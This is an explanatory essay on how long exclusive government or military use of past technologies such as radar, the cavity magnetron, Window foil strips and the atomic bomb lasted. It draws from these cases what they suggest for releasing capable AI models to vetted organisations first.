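# How long exclusive government or military use of past strategic technologies lasted, and what it suggests for vetted-first access to AI

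## What counts as exclusive use, and how to time its end

Governments and armed forces have often been the first to use an important technology, and for a while the only ones. Soldiers or spies had radar, the atomic bomb, strong encryption, satellite navigation and photography from orbit before anyone else did. The question of how long such a head start lasts came up again in 2026, when the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems began giving some of them to approved organisations first, and to the public later or not at all. There are a fair number of past cases to learn from, but each gives several answers, which can differ by decades.

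Exclusive use of satellite photography lasted about twenty months if it ended when the United States' main rival had the technology, or about forty years if it ended when private customers could buy detailed American pictures. An American satellite returned its first usable film in August 1960, and a Soviet one did the same in the spring of 1962. Private customers could not buy American satellite pictures with one-metre detail until about 2000. Anyone who quotes either figure as "how long it lasted" has chosen one of these end points, often without noticing.

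### Starting and stopping the clock

The *exclusive period* runs from a holder's first working use of a technology until a named end point. Working use means that the thing does its job. A patent or a theory on paper does not start the clock, and neither does a public announcement, which for a secret technology may come decades late or never. The *end point* is the event one takes to end exclusivity, and four are worth separating:

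- *Replication*: a rival builds or obtains the same capability, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb in 1949.
- *Countermeasure*: a rival finds a way to blunt the capability without having it. Bomber crews in the Second World War did this to radar by dropping strips of foil, which filled the screens with false echoes.
- *Workaround*: outsiders get most of the benefit without access to the restricted item. In the 1990s civilian users of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, broadcast corrections from receivers at known positions and so cancelled most of the error that the US military was deliberately putting into the public signal.
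- *Public availability*: anyone, or any paying customer, can lawfully use the capability. Accurate GPS got there in 2000, when the United States switched the error off.

The events that could mark the end of exclusive use can happen in any order, and some never happen. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but eight decades later nobody can lawfully buy one.

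Government secrecy orders have precise end dates, but these reflect when officials gave up control and are poor evidence of when anyone else caught up. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the more than 11,000 patent applications that the US patent office ordered into secrecy during the Second World War, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials. Officials could lift an order once the enemy had comparable technology, but four agencies had to agree, the process took two to six months, and one account from 1945 described a natural tendency to "play it safe". In the records of the main wartime research agency, Gross found only 311 lifted orders among 4,837. Most orders instead ended together on 30 November 1945, because the war was over.

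A technology's importance is also a poor substitute for exclusive use, because several rivals can hold an important technology at once. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) treats a technology's strategic level as the product of three things: its economic or military usefulness, the side effects that firms and individual military services would neglect if left alone, and the degree to which those effects favour one nation over another. The paper dates radar as a strategic asset from roughly 1930 to 1945, although Britain, Germany and the United States all had working sets by the time war broke out. Ding and Dafoe also argue that strategic level is not intrinsic to a technology, since it depends partly on how fast the technology crosses borders. If that is right, a duration measured in one period does not automatically apply to another.

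### One holder, a few holders, or a better version

"Exclusive" covers three situations. In a *monopoly*, only one party has the technology, as the United States did with the atomic bomb until 1949. A *small group of holders* replaced that monopoly, and it has stayed small. One reason, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even so, keeping the group small has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. In a *quality gap*, everyone has some version of the technology, but one party has a better one.

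The Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* distinguishes between being the only one with a technology and having a better version of it. When the United States built the atomic bomb, its enemies had only ordinary explosives, since there is no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city. When it built stealth bombers, its enemies had somewhat less stealthy planes. The post groups AI with the stealth bomber in all but the most extreme scenarios, because being two years behind means having worse AI rather than none.

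A quality gap has no natural end, so timing it means choosing a threshold. The first American spy photographs were much coarser than one metre, and images of that 1960 quality were on the market in the 1980s. Using that quality as the threshold takes more than a decade off the forty years. The leader may also keep improving, in which case the rival reaches every fixed threshold but never closes the gap.

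### How exclusivity ends

The event that ends exclusive use is separate from what caused it. One cause is *independent rediscovery*, in which someone outside finds the same thing without a leak. Researchers in California published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, unaware that a British intelligence agency had discovered it several years earlier, so tighter security around the British files could not have prevented the publication.

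*Espionage* and *capture* both give a rival the secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence before its first test, but the Soviet version still took four more years. Stolen plans let a rival start work, but the technology counts as replicated only once the rival's version functions. Equipment flown over enemy territory is captured sooner or later. The Germans recovered a British bomber's radar near Rotterdam in 1943, within days of the first use of that type of radar over Germany.

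A *leak* makes a secret public. American agencies must declassify documents after 25 years unless an exception applies, with stricter tests for exceptions at 50 years, but Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argues that many important secrets may now come out within months or a few years. Newspapers no longer control what reaches the public, and agencies rely on contractors and technologists who feel less loyalty than career staff did. Agencies also break into the same phones and software that ordinary citizens use, and the owners may detect them. The evidence is a series of prominent breaches rather than a count, so the direction of the trend is more believable than any particular number. Most of the argument also concerns secret operations, and learning that an agency can do something does not immediately let a reader do it too.

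*Commercial competition* ends exclusivity when firms see a market and build for it, whether or not they have any interest in the original secret. *Deliberate release* ends it when the holder decides to, as happened with patent secrecy orders in 1945. By the end of that year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy. Gross also checked whether the secrets had held until then, by tracing new technical terms from the titles of secret patents through other patents and the wider literature. The terms rarely appeared before the war ended. Release rather than leakage therefore seems to have ended public secrecy for most of these inventions, though the method cannot detect what an enemy laboratory knew.

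These routes fall into two families, work that rivals do themselves and knowledge that flows to them from the holder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, puts both into one equation. A follower closes a starting gap G₀ through its own research, at rate a, and through diffusion, at a rate δ that acts on whatever gap remains. The time it needs is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

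In one set of the paper's calculations, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from about 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. These figures come from assumed rates, not measurements. The formula itself is more instructive. As the diffusion rate δ falls to zero, the catch-up time T approaches G₀/a, the time the follower would need through its own research alone. On these assumptions, even perfect secrecy delays the follower only for a fixed time, unless the follower does no research of its own.

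### Reading a set of cases

A *base rate* is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) provides one for ordinary commerce. The paper measures the time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of later competitors for 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average was almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to 1986. These products are not closely comparable to secret weapons, because they were on open sale and competitors could buy them and take them apart. Even within commerce, the average fell nearly tenfold, so a base rate pooled over the whole century would not accurately describe its early or late years.

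A *censored case* is one still running when observed, so only its minimum duration is known. American patent secrecy has many such cases. Congress made it a peacetime power in 1951, with orders renewable each year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Over the five years to that date, the patent office imposed 674 orders and rescinded 81, with none rescinded in fiscal 2021. At least 5,797 of the orders in force were therefore more than five years old. An average of the 81 finished orders would leave out nearly all the orders, especially the long-lived ones. Unfinished cases should therefore stay in the set, each counted as "at least this long".

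A harder problem is that historians can only time the secrets they know about. A secret kept for fifty years and still unknown is missing from their data, which makes secrets in general look shorter-lived than they are. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the government classifies even the list of topics that can trigger a patent secrecy review. The most recent version with its contents disclosed dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators; a 2009 version was released almost wholly redacted.

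The opposite error is also possible. A rival that has stolen or rediscovered a technology has good reason to keep quiet, so the recorded date of replication may be too late. I would not guess the net effect across all technologies.

The distortion should be small for nuclear weapons, because other states can detect their tests, and large for codes and software flaws, because their use leaves little trace.

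### Vetted-first access to AI

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model can write, program or answer questions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a service, and can therefore monitor their use and cut off their access. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*, and nobody can recall the copies. The *open-weight lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

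*Vetted-first access* means releasing an AI model or capability to approved users before, or instead of, the public. It is possible only while the model is closed. In the best-known example, Project Glasswing, the developer Anthropic gave selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the policy institute IAPS, had earlier set out a scale for such decisions with three levels. Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities that as many defenders as possible should adopt, Manage Access controls distribution and favours certain defenders, and Deny by Default confines the riskiest capabilities to a select few. Vetted-first access covers the two stricter levels.

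Vetted-first access is meant to give society time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this time an *adaptation buffer*, the interval between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability (one with both helpful and harmful uses) and its wide availability. Strictly, the buffer starts slightly earlier, once there is a clear forecast that the capability is coming, so better forecasting lengthens it just as slower release does.

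Toner expects the buffer to close because matching any fixed level of AI ability rapidly gets cheaper, even as training the best model of the day gets more expensive. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. This also limits the comparison with stealth bombers. A lead in AI in general may be a gap in quality, but the ability to break into a particular power grid is closer to something an attacker either has or lacks. Once a laggard gains that ability, it has caught up for that purpose, however far ahead the leader has moved.

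Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, favour managed access to give defenders a head start, but concede that it delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They also argue that the head start helps little unless defenders get the staff and tools to use it.

The buffer and the exclusive period can end at very different times. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had a model that scored close to Mythos on tests of cyber ability. By the standard of replication, Anthropic's monopoly was nearly over. But if the second developer also screens its users, the public still has no access and the buffer continues with two holders. It could end if thieves copied the parameters, or if a competitor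 trained its own model on the restricted model's answers, a technique called distillation. Otherwise, it lasts until an open-weight model catches up, which Ee and Kraprayoon estimate takes about eight months, based on past trends.

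## Radar, 1935 to 1947

No country ever had radar to itself, but for a few years Britain and then the Allies had the best version of one component. Radar finds distant objects by radio echo. A transmitter sends out radio waves for about a millionth of a second, then stays silent for a few thousandths of a second while a receiver listens. The waves travel out and back at the speed of light, c, so an object whose echo arrives after a time t is ct/2 away. *Radar*, an official 1945 report by the American Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, gives the example of an object 1,000 yards away, whose echo takes six millionths of a second. To find the direction, the operator turns an aerial that concentrates the waves into a beam and notes where it points when the echo is strongest.

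A narrow radar beam separates targets that a broad one would blur together. A beam's width is roughly proportional to λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the aerial, so halving the wavelength either halves the beam's width or allows an aerial half as wide to produce the same beam.

This mattered most in aircraft, which cannot carry large aerials. The first airborne sets used a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, which gave a broad beam. Much of the beam hit the ground, and the echo hid anything farther away than the aircraft's own height. A night fighter at 10,000 feet could detect nothing beyond about two miles. A wavelength near 10 centimetres would solve the problem, but in 1939 the known transmitters for such short waves produced only about a hundredth of the power needed.

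### Several inventors

The basic technique was public. In 1925 the physicists Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve, in Washington, used radio pulses to measure the height of the ionosphere, a reflecting layer of the upper atmosphere, and researchers in other countries adopted the method. Engineers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany then each thought of aiming pulses at ships and aircraft, and each country kept its work secret from the others. In Germany, Rudolf Kühnhold began trials for a naval radar in 1933. The US Naval Research Laboratory started work on a pulsed set in January 1934. The Scottish scientist Robert Watson-Watt sent the British government a plan in February 1935, and an experimental station was running on the east coast by summer.

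The historian Louis Brown called the claim that "We invented it in Britain and everyone copied it from us" one of the "great radar myths", according to Blackwell's synopsis of a history of radar in 13 countries. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* rejects the related belief that Germany learned radar's military value from British sets after 1940.

Britain and Germany both had early-warning radars in 1939, but the designs differed. Britain's Chain Home network had five stations working around the Thames estuary by March 1938, and more along the south and east coasts by the outbreak of war. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) gives its range as about 150 miles for aircraft at 15,000 feet. Chain Home used wavelengths of 10 to 13 metres, which required masts about 100 metres high.

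Germany's equivalent, Freya, grew out of Kühnhold's trials. The glossary in *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* lists its band as 90 to 120 megahertz, or wavelengths of about 2.5 to 3.3 metres. With an aerial of the same size, Freya's beam would therefore be about a quarter as wide as Chain Home's, so by that measure the German set was more advanced.

Britain was ahead in how it used radar. Chain Home stations reported to control rooms, where controllers directed fighters by a reliable new radio telephone. Friendly aircraft carried a device that identified them on the radar screen. The Royal Air Force (RAF) could therefore keep its fighters on the ground until a raid approached, instead of wearing them out on patrol. This advantage came from organisation and did not depend on a monopoly on the equipment. If exclusivity ends when the main enemy has its own version, the exclusive period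 for radar itself was zero.

### The cavity magnetron

Britain's best claim to exclusive use is the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that finally produced high power at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. In a magnetron, a magnetic field makes electrons circle a central electrode, the cathode. In the cavity version, a copper block surrounds the cathode, and several holes in the block open onto the central space. Electrons sweeping past these openings set up strong radio oscillations in the holes, as air blown across the neck of a bottle produces a note. The size of the holes determines the wavelength.

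John Randall and Henry Boot, physicists at Birmingham University with an Admiralty contract, worked out their design for the cavity magnetron in one afternoon in November 1939. They first ran the device on 21 February 1940, with sealing wax in its joints and a vacuum pump attached. It produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres. *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) puts this at about a hundred times the power previously available at that wavelength.

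The first cavity magnetron needed a pump and a large electromagnet, so it could not go into an aircraft. Eric Megaw's group at the General Electric Company (GEC) in Wembley turned it into a sealed, portable device, but the early tubes wore out quickly at high power. In May 1940 Maurice Ponte, of a French radio company, brought Megaw a different kind of magnetron with an oxide-coated cathode, which solved the problem. GEC did not tell Ponte about the cavity design but used his type of cathode in it. By August, GEC's twelfth tube gave about 10 kilowatts.

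Britain voluntarily shared its new magnetron tube with the United States after seven months of sole possession. Sir Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the government, had proposed giving Britain's military secrets to the United States and Canada in exchange for help with development and production, and Winston Churchill approved the plan on 9 August 1940. Members of the Tizard Mission first showed the magnetron to American scientists in Washington on 19 September.

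Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the tube on 6 October and then X-rayed it, finding eight cavities where the British drawings showed six. Megaw, reached by telephone, eventually remembered that he had forgotten to have the drawings revised. Bell delivered five working copies by 2 December, less than eleven weeks after the first disclosure. They went to the new Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set up that autumn to design radars around the magnetron. Even with a sample, the drawings and the maker's help, getting microwave radar into service took longer than copying the tube. According to the Joint Board's report, American forces received no microwave sets for operational use during 1941.

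### Who else had one

Neither government knew that other countries had built cavity magnetrons first. In Leningrad in 1936 and 1937, the engineers Alekseev and Malyarov got about 300 watts at 9 centimetres from a four-cavity tube, but could not raise the power without burning the cathode. They published the design in a Soviet physics journal in 1940. In Japan, Shigeru Nakajima's group had a tube giving 500 watts at 10 centimetres by April 1939, ten months before the Birmingham test. Nakajima saw the British magnetron in London's Science Museum in 1953 and at first could not tell it from his own.

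How much Germany knew is less clear. Redhead writes that German laboratories did no work on cavity magnetrons before 1939, and that the Soviet results were unknown abroad until after Randall and Boot's invention. Blanchard and colleagues, however, list cavity designs that the German firm Telefunken patented in 1935 and 1938. Bernard Lovell, who led the development of Britain's bombing radar, describes a secret German report on a captured British set in a 2007 recording, *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*. The report's author, a Telefunken engineer, remarked in passing that the magnetron was a copy of a Russian patent. Redhead may be right that Germany had built nothing, since a patent is not a working transmitter, but the principle was almost certainly known in Berlin by 1943.

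A presentation by the IET, an engineering institution, perhaps gives the fairest description of the British lead. According to the presentation, nobody in 1939 had a compact, pulsed cavity magnetron that produced 10 kilowatts at such short wavelengths and suited mass production. Britain had one within a year. Britain's exclusive advantage was therefore a manufacturable product, and other countries failed to turn their own tubes into one for reasons that had little to do with British secrecy.

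Redhead knows of no Soviet radar that used the Leningrad design. Japan did put a magnetron of about 6 kilowatts into service, in a naval radar fitted to a few large warships and submarines (Burman 2012). But *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), an American defence study, found that Japan's army and navy ran separate radar programmes and did not coordinate them with each other, or even within each service.

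The German engineer told Lovell in the 1970s that Hitler had ordered Telefunken to ignore the magnetron and carry on with existing equipment. The claim rests on one man's memory after thirty years, but it is plausible because Lovell's own laboratory received a similar order in 1940, and a deputy director had to persuade his chief to let a small group continue.

### Whether to risk it over Germany

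By 1942 the RAF badly needed a better way to find targets at night. Its radio navigation aids depended on stations in Britain and reached only about 220 miles. H2S, the radar that Lovell's team was building, had no such limit. It swept a 10-centimetre beam across the ground below the bomber and displayed a map on which towns stood out from open country and water.

German guns or fighters were bound to bring down a bomber carrying a magnetron. The magnetron's copper block was too solid for a small explosive charge to destroy, and an expert who recovered it would quickly see how it worked. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted H2S to use a klystron instead, a more fragile microwave tube that a charge could destroy. When the team tried one, the power fell by a factor of 20 to 30, and the set could pick out a town at only 10 miles instead of 35.

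The team also argued that Germany would need about two years to turn a captured tube into a working radar, and that it might well be developing such radars already. Churchill sided with the team and released the magnetron to Bomber Command on 15 September 1942.

Meanwhile Coastal Command, which hunted submarines, was waiting for the same components. German submarines had begun carrying a receiver called Metox, which picked up the 1.5-metre radar of patrol aircraft in time for the submarine to dive. Metox could not detect 10-centimetre waves, and the Germans were unlikely to recover a magnetron from an aircraft lost at sea.

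Lovell estimated in *My paper on the story of the magnetron* that the wish to keep the device secret delayed operations by six months. He thought the delay made little difference to the bombers, but that earlier use at sea would have saved nearly a million tons of merchant shipping. He called the figure "just calculation", and it assumes that German submarine crews would have been as slow to recognise the new radar in 1942 as they were in 1943. Still, holding the device back to protect the secret clearly did harm, and the harm fell on people other than those guarding it.

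### Capture, detection and copying

H2S was first used in action on the night of 30 January 1943, when thirteen bombers marked targets in Hamburg with it. Three nights later, a German night fighter shot down a Stirling bomber carrying a set near Rotterdam, and the explosive charge failed to go off. German technicians recovered everything but the screen, and engineers met at Telefunken's offices on 23 February to study the equipment. They later rebuilt a set with their own screen on an anti-aircraft tower in Berlin and got a clear picture of the city.

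Germany's quickest countermeasure was a receiver, because detecting a radar does not require a powerful transmitter. Naxos, which warned of 10-centimetre signals and gave night fighters a bearing on the bombers sending them, came into use in September 1943, within eight months of the first H2S raid. Its effect is doubtful, because the crystals in the receiver were fragile and hard to mass-produce, and the Luftwaffe had only a few dozen sets by the spring of 1944.

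When the RAF learned of Naxos, some officers wanted to abandon H2S, but the bombers kept it. Dudley Saward, Bomber Command's liaison officer with the radar laboratories, checked the records and found that losses had fallen from about 4 per cent of sorties to 2 per cent since Naxos appeared. A new display that let H2S crews see approaching fighters may partly explain the fall.

Redhead reports that German firms copied the magnetron soon after the capture, including its British type number. A complete radar took much longer. The German electronics industry had stopped microwave research shortly before the Stirling crashed, and it had no supply of suitable crystals. It built a handful of ground-mapping sets in 1944. Berlin, the first night-fighter radar based on the British tube, arrived in April 1945, very close to the H2S team's guess of two years. Only about 25 sets saw service before Germany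 surrendered.

By then the Allies had newer 3-centimetre radars, which gave sharper pictures and had been in use on American and British bombers since late 1943. Germany captured one in 1944 and was producing its magnetron by early 1945. Capturing radars helped Germany follow the Allies, but it was always copying an older model than the ones they were using. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that the Allies were two or three years ahead of Germany in radar.

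### Window

British commanders faced the same dilemma over Window, a much cheaper secret technology that used foil strips to blind radar. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects its signal strongly. The most effective version was black paper backed with aluminium foil and cut to 27 centimetres, a length that suited the radar that directed German guns and searchlights.

The British researcher Gerald Touch had suggested something similar in 1937, and Joan Curran worked out a practical method early in 1942. German scientists also had the idea, which they called Düppel. *Düppel considerations* describes a wartime timetable with an entry for August 1941 and another for a January 1942 conference of professors on protecting German radar from the strips. Japan developed its own version and used it in the Solomon Islands in mid-1943.

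For more than a year, Britain and Germany each knew how to blind the other's radar but refrained because they feared that the first raid would show the other side how to do it. An enemy could copy Window, the British radar-blinding strips, by picking one off the ground and measuring it, whereas an enemy who had a magnetron still faced two years of engineering. Cherwell warned that the Luftwaffe would copy the strips and could start a new bombing campaign against British cities, and RAF Fighter Command kept Window out of use until July 1943. By then its fighters were getting 10-centimetre radars, which commanders expected to work despite German strips.

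The RAF first dropped Window on the night of 24 July 1943, when 791 bombers raided Hamburg. Crews pushed out a bundle every minute. Searchlights wandered, guns fired at random, and ground controllers could not direct the night fighters. One radio message, reproduced by the History Learning Site, read "The enemy are reproducing themselves". Twelve bombers, or 1.5 per cent, failed to return, compared with about 4 per cent earlier in the year. The raids on the city over the following days killed around 40,000 people.

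The effect soon weakened. The RAF lost 3.0 per cent of its sorties across all night operations in the ten days from 24 July, though that average includes other targets and a raid in a violent storm. German pilots began searching for bombers by eye over the burning cities, and engineers modified the gun-laying radar to filter out some of the false echoes. German bombers dropped their own strips over Britain on the night of 7 October. Britain's exclusive use of Window in the European war had lasted 75 days, after Britain had held it back for about eighteen months.

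Using Window earlier might have saved bombers, but it would also have invited earlier German retaliation, when fewer British fighters had radar that could cope with it. Bomber Command lost 584 aircraft between January and April 1943. If Window had cut the loss rate from 4 per cent to 3, roughly 150 of them would have returned. The British feared that using Window would teach Germany something new, but German scientists already understood it. The British could not have known this, and the Germans did not know that the British understood it either.

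### Publication and civilian use

The wartime governments released most of this quickly. The Joint Board's report, which explained radar and the magnetron's part in it, went on public sale in 1945 for 15 cents. The Air Ministry described its jamming campaign at the end of that year, as The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946) reported. Randall, Boot and Megaw published technical accounts in 1946. The United States kept the design of the atomic bomb secret, but it let the MIT laboratory's staff write textbooks on microwave radar. Their 28-volume Radiation Laboratory Series began to appear in 1947 and included a volume on magnetrons in 1948.

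Civilian use of the cavity magnetron also began within about two years of the war's end. Raytheon, which had made the tubes for the military, put a microwave oven on sale in 1947. Civilian use of radar as a whole began in 1935, the same year as the British programme. From the middle of that year, the French liner *Normandie* carried an obstacle detector that used an earlier magnetron without cavities.

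How long exclusive use of the cavity magnetron lasted depends as much on the starting date chosen as on the end date. A count from the Birmingham test includes almost three years in which Britain kept the device away from German-held territory, while a count from the first H2S raid measures how long the advantage lasted after the RAF began flying the magnetron over that territory.

| End point for the cavity magnetron | Date | Time since the Birmingham test, February 1940 | Time since the first H2S raid, January 1943 |
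|---|---|---|---|
| Independent invention in Japan | April 1939 | 10 months earlier | Almost 4 years earlier |
| Disclosure to the United States | September 1940 | 7 months | Over 2 years earlier |
| German capture of a set | February 1943 | Almost 3 years | 3 days |
| Countermeasure: Naxos in use | September 1943 | 3 years 7 months | About 8 months |
| Replication: Berlin night-fighter radar in service | April 1945 | 5 years 2 months | About 2 years 3 months |
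| Public availability: microwave oven on sale | 1947 | About 7 years | About 4 years |

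## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to the present

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and six weeks, from its first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Both dates are firm, which is unusual for a secret technology. The Soviet Union did not announce its test, but the explosion left radioactive traces in the air. On 9 September, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave President Truman a report of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific (Burr, 2019).

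American intelligence had expected the monopoly to last about eight years, and the general who ran the American project had expected fifteen to twenty. After 1949, forecasters instead predicted that many more countries would soon have the bomb, but only nine have it today.

### Fissile material

An atomic bomb releases energy through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split heavy atoms and each split frees more neutrons. It needs fissile material, which in practice means uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers have to separate the two by their slight difference in mass. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but a reactor running on natural uranium turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract.

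A uranium bomb is fairly easy to design, because it can fire one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel. Plutonium starts to react too early for that, so the designers surrounded a ball of plutonium with explosives that crushed it inwards. This method, called implosion, was much harder to get right.

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, built both uranium and plutonium bombs. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that 60 per cent of the money went to the Oak Ridge site, which mainly separated uranium, 20 per cent to the Hanford plutonium plant, and 4 per cent to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. A forecaster who judged the Soviet Union by its physicists could therefore expect a bomb much sooner than one who judged it by its factories and mines.

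### What forecasters expected

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Committee of project scientists | June 1945 | Within three or four years |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 1945 | In 15 to 20 years |
| Irving Langmuir, Nobel laureate in chemistry | November 1945 | In three years |
| US central intelligence staff | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
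| CIA | December 1947 | Not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 |
| US Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee | July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

Scientists came closest to predicting how long the American monopoly would last. Houghton (2013) shows in *The Principal Uncertainty* that many of them had studied or worked with Soviet physicists before the war and thought highly of them. In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos signed a memorandum warning against using the American timetable as a guide to how long another country would need. The United States had taken six and a half years from the discovery of fission, but it had not known whether a bomb would work, and now everyone knew it would.

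Groves doubted Soviet industry more than Soviet science. He knew what the American plants had required, and he had seen Germany, a stronger industrial power, fail to support a bomb programme. American manufacturers encouraged his doubts. In May 1945 a DuPont man who knew of the company's work on an ammonia plant in Moscow told him that Soviet mechanics had let machinery "pound itself to death". He thought the Soviet Union would take far too long to copy Hanford, even with the blueprints. Truman believed the Soviet Union would never manage it.

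The intelligence estimates depended mostly on uranium supply. Groves (1945) reported in December that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of uranium output from the countries then producing it. The figure covered only existing mines, and nobody had yet searched thoroughly for others. The best ore under Western control was at least half uranium, whereas Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet uranium shortage would cancel out any help from captured German scientists or from spies.

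Early in 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. Analysts worked out that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the conclusion because they estimated that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to run them.

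In June 1947 the same analysts calculated a worst case. They assumed that the Soviet Union had at most a small experimental reactor, like the one the United States had started in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to a test, so the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was January 1950. Steury criticises the use of American experience as a template, but it predicted this interval to within a month. The Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946, and the test came 32 months later. The analysts had placed the reactor's start six months too late. Their larger mistake was to assume that a country short of uranium could not come close to the American pace.

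New information did little to change American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have its first bomb. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) accepted that earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low. It raised the number of bombs the Soviet Union might have by 1955, to 20 or at most 50, but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949) gave the same date on 1 July, and another report repeated it on 24 August, five days before the first Soviet test. Some CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 three weeks after the test, and three days before Truman announced it, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

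In Moscow the same test was late. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had first promised a bomb for 1947.

### What ended the monopoly

Soviet spies obtained a great deal of information about the bomb before 1945, but the Soviet government did little with it for years. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that an agent in London passed on a secret British report in the autumn of 1941 concluding that a bomb was possible. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory.

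Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's first priority. Ord explains why a demonstration matters so much by comparing a bomb programme to an auction in which every bidder pays but only a high enough bid wins anything. A government that does not know the price may spend a fortune and get no weapon. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built for a sum that one country could afford.

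The United States also published part of the method. Groves expected his scientists to talk once they went home, so he commissioned an official account, the Smyth Report, to mark what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret. It came out on 12 August 1945 and covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out implosion. Ord thinks the report would have helped most countries more than it helped the Soviet Union, which already knew much of its content from spies and used it mainly to check the spies' reports.

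One slip did help Soviet readers. The first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stall a reactor, but the editors cut the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

The spies' most valuable information probably concerned plutonium. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium was evenly mixed with the material that slows the neutrons, and calculated that these would not run on natural uranium. In 1943 they learned from intelligence that the Americans and British were building reactors that would run on natural uranium and produce plutonium for a bomb. They soon found the right arrangement, a lattice of separate uranium lumps. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, were under pressure to be quick, so they decided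 to copy the American plutonium bomb from the description Klaus Fuchs had supplied.

Besides Fuchs, Theodore Hall, who was 19, and the machinist David Greenglass also passed secrets from Los Alamos. The project's security force tapped phones and opened mail but caught none of them there (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). Historians were still identifying spies seventy years later. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported on a man called Seborer. Ord estimates that key American and British ideas reached Moscow between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

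Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union are rough. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a contemporary news report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Ord writes that the usual estimate for all the spying combined is also one to two years. He adds that the historian Richard Rhodes favours two years, mainly because the Soviet Union learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. A summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives "months or even years". Wellerstein doubts that anyone can estimate the time saved in numbers, because Soviet scientists distrusted the stolen material and repeated the work themselves.

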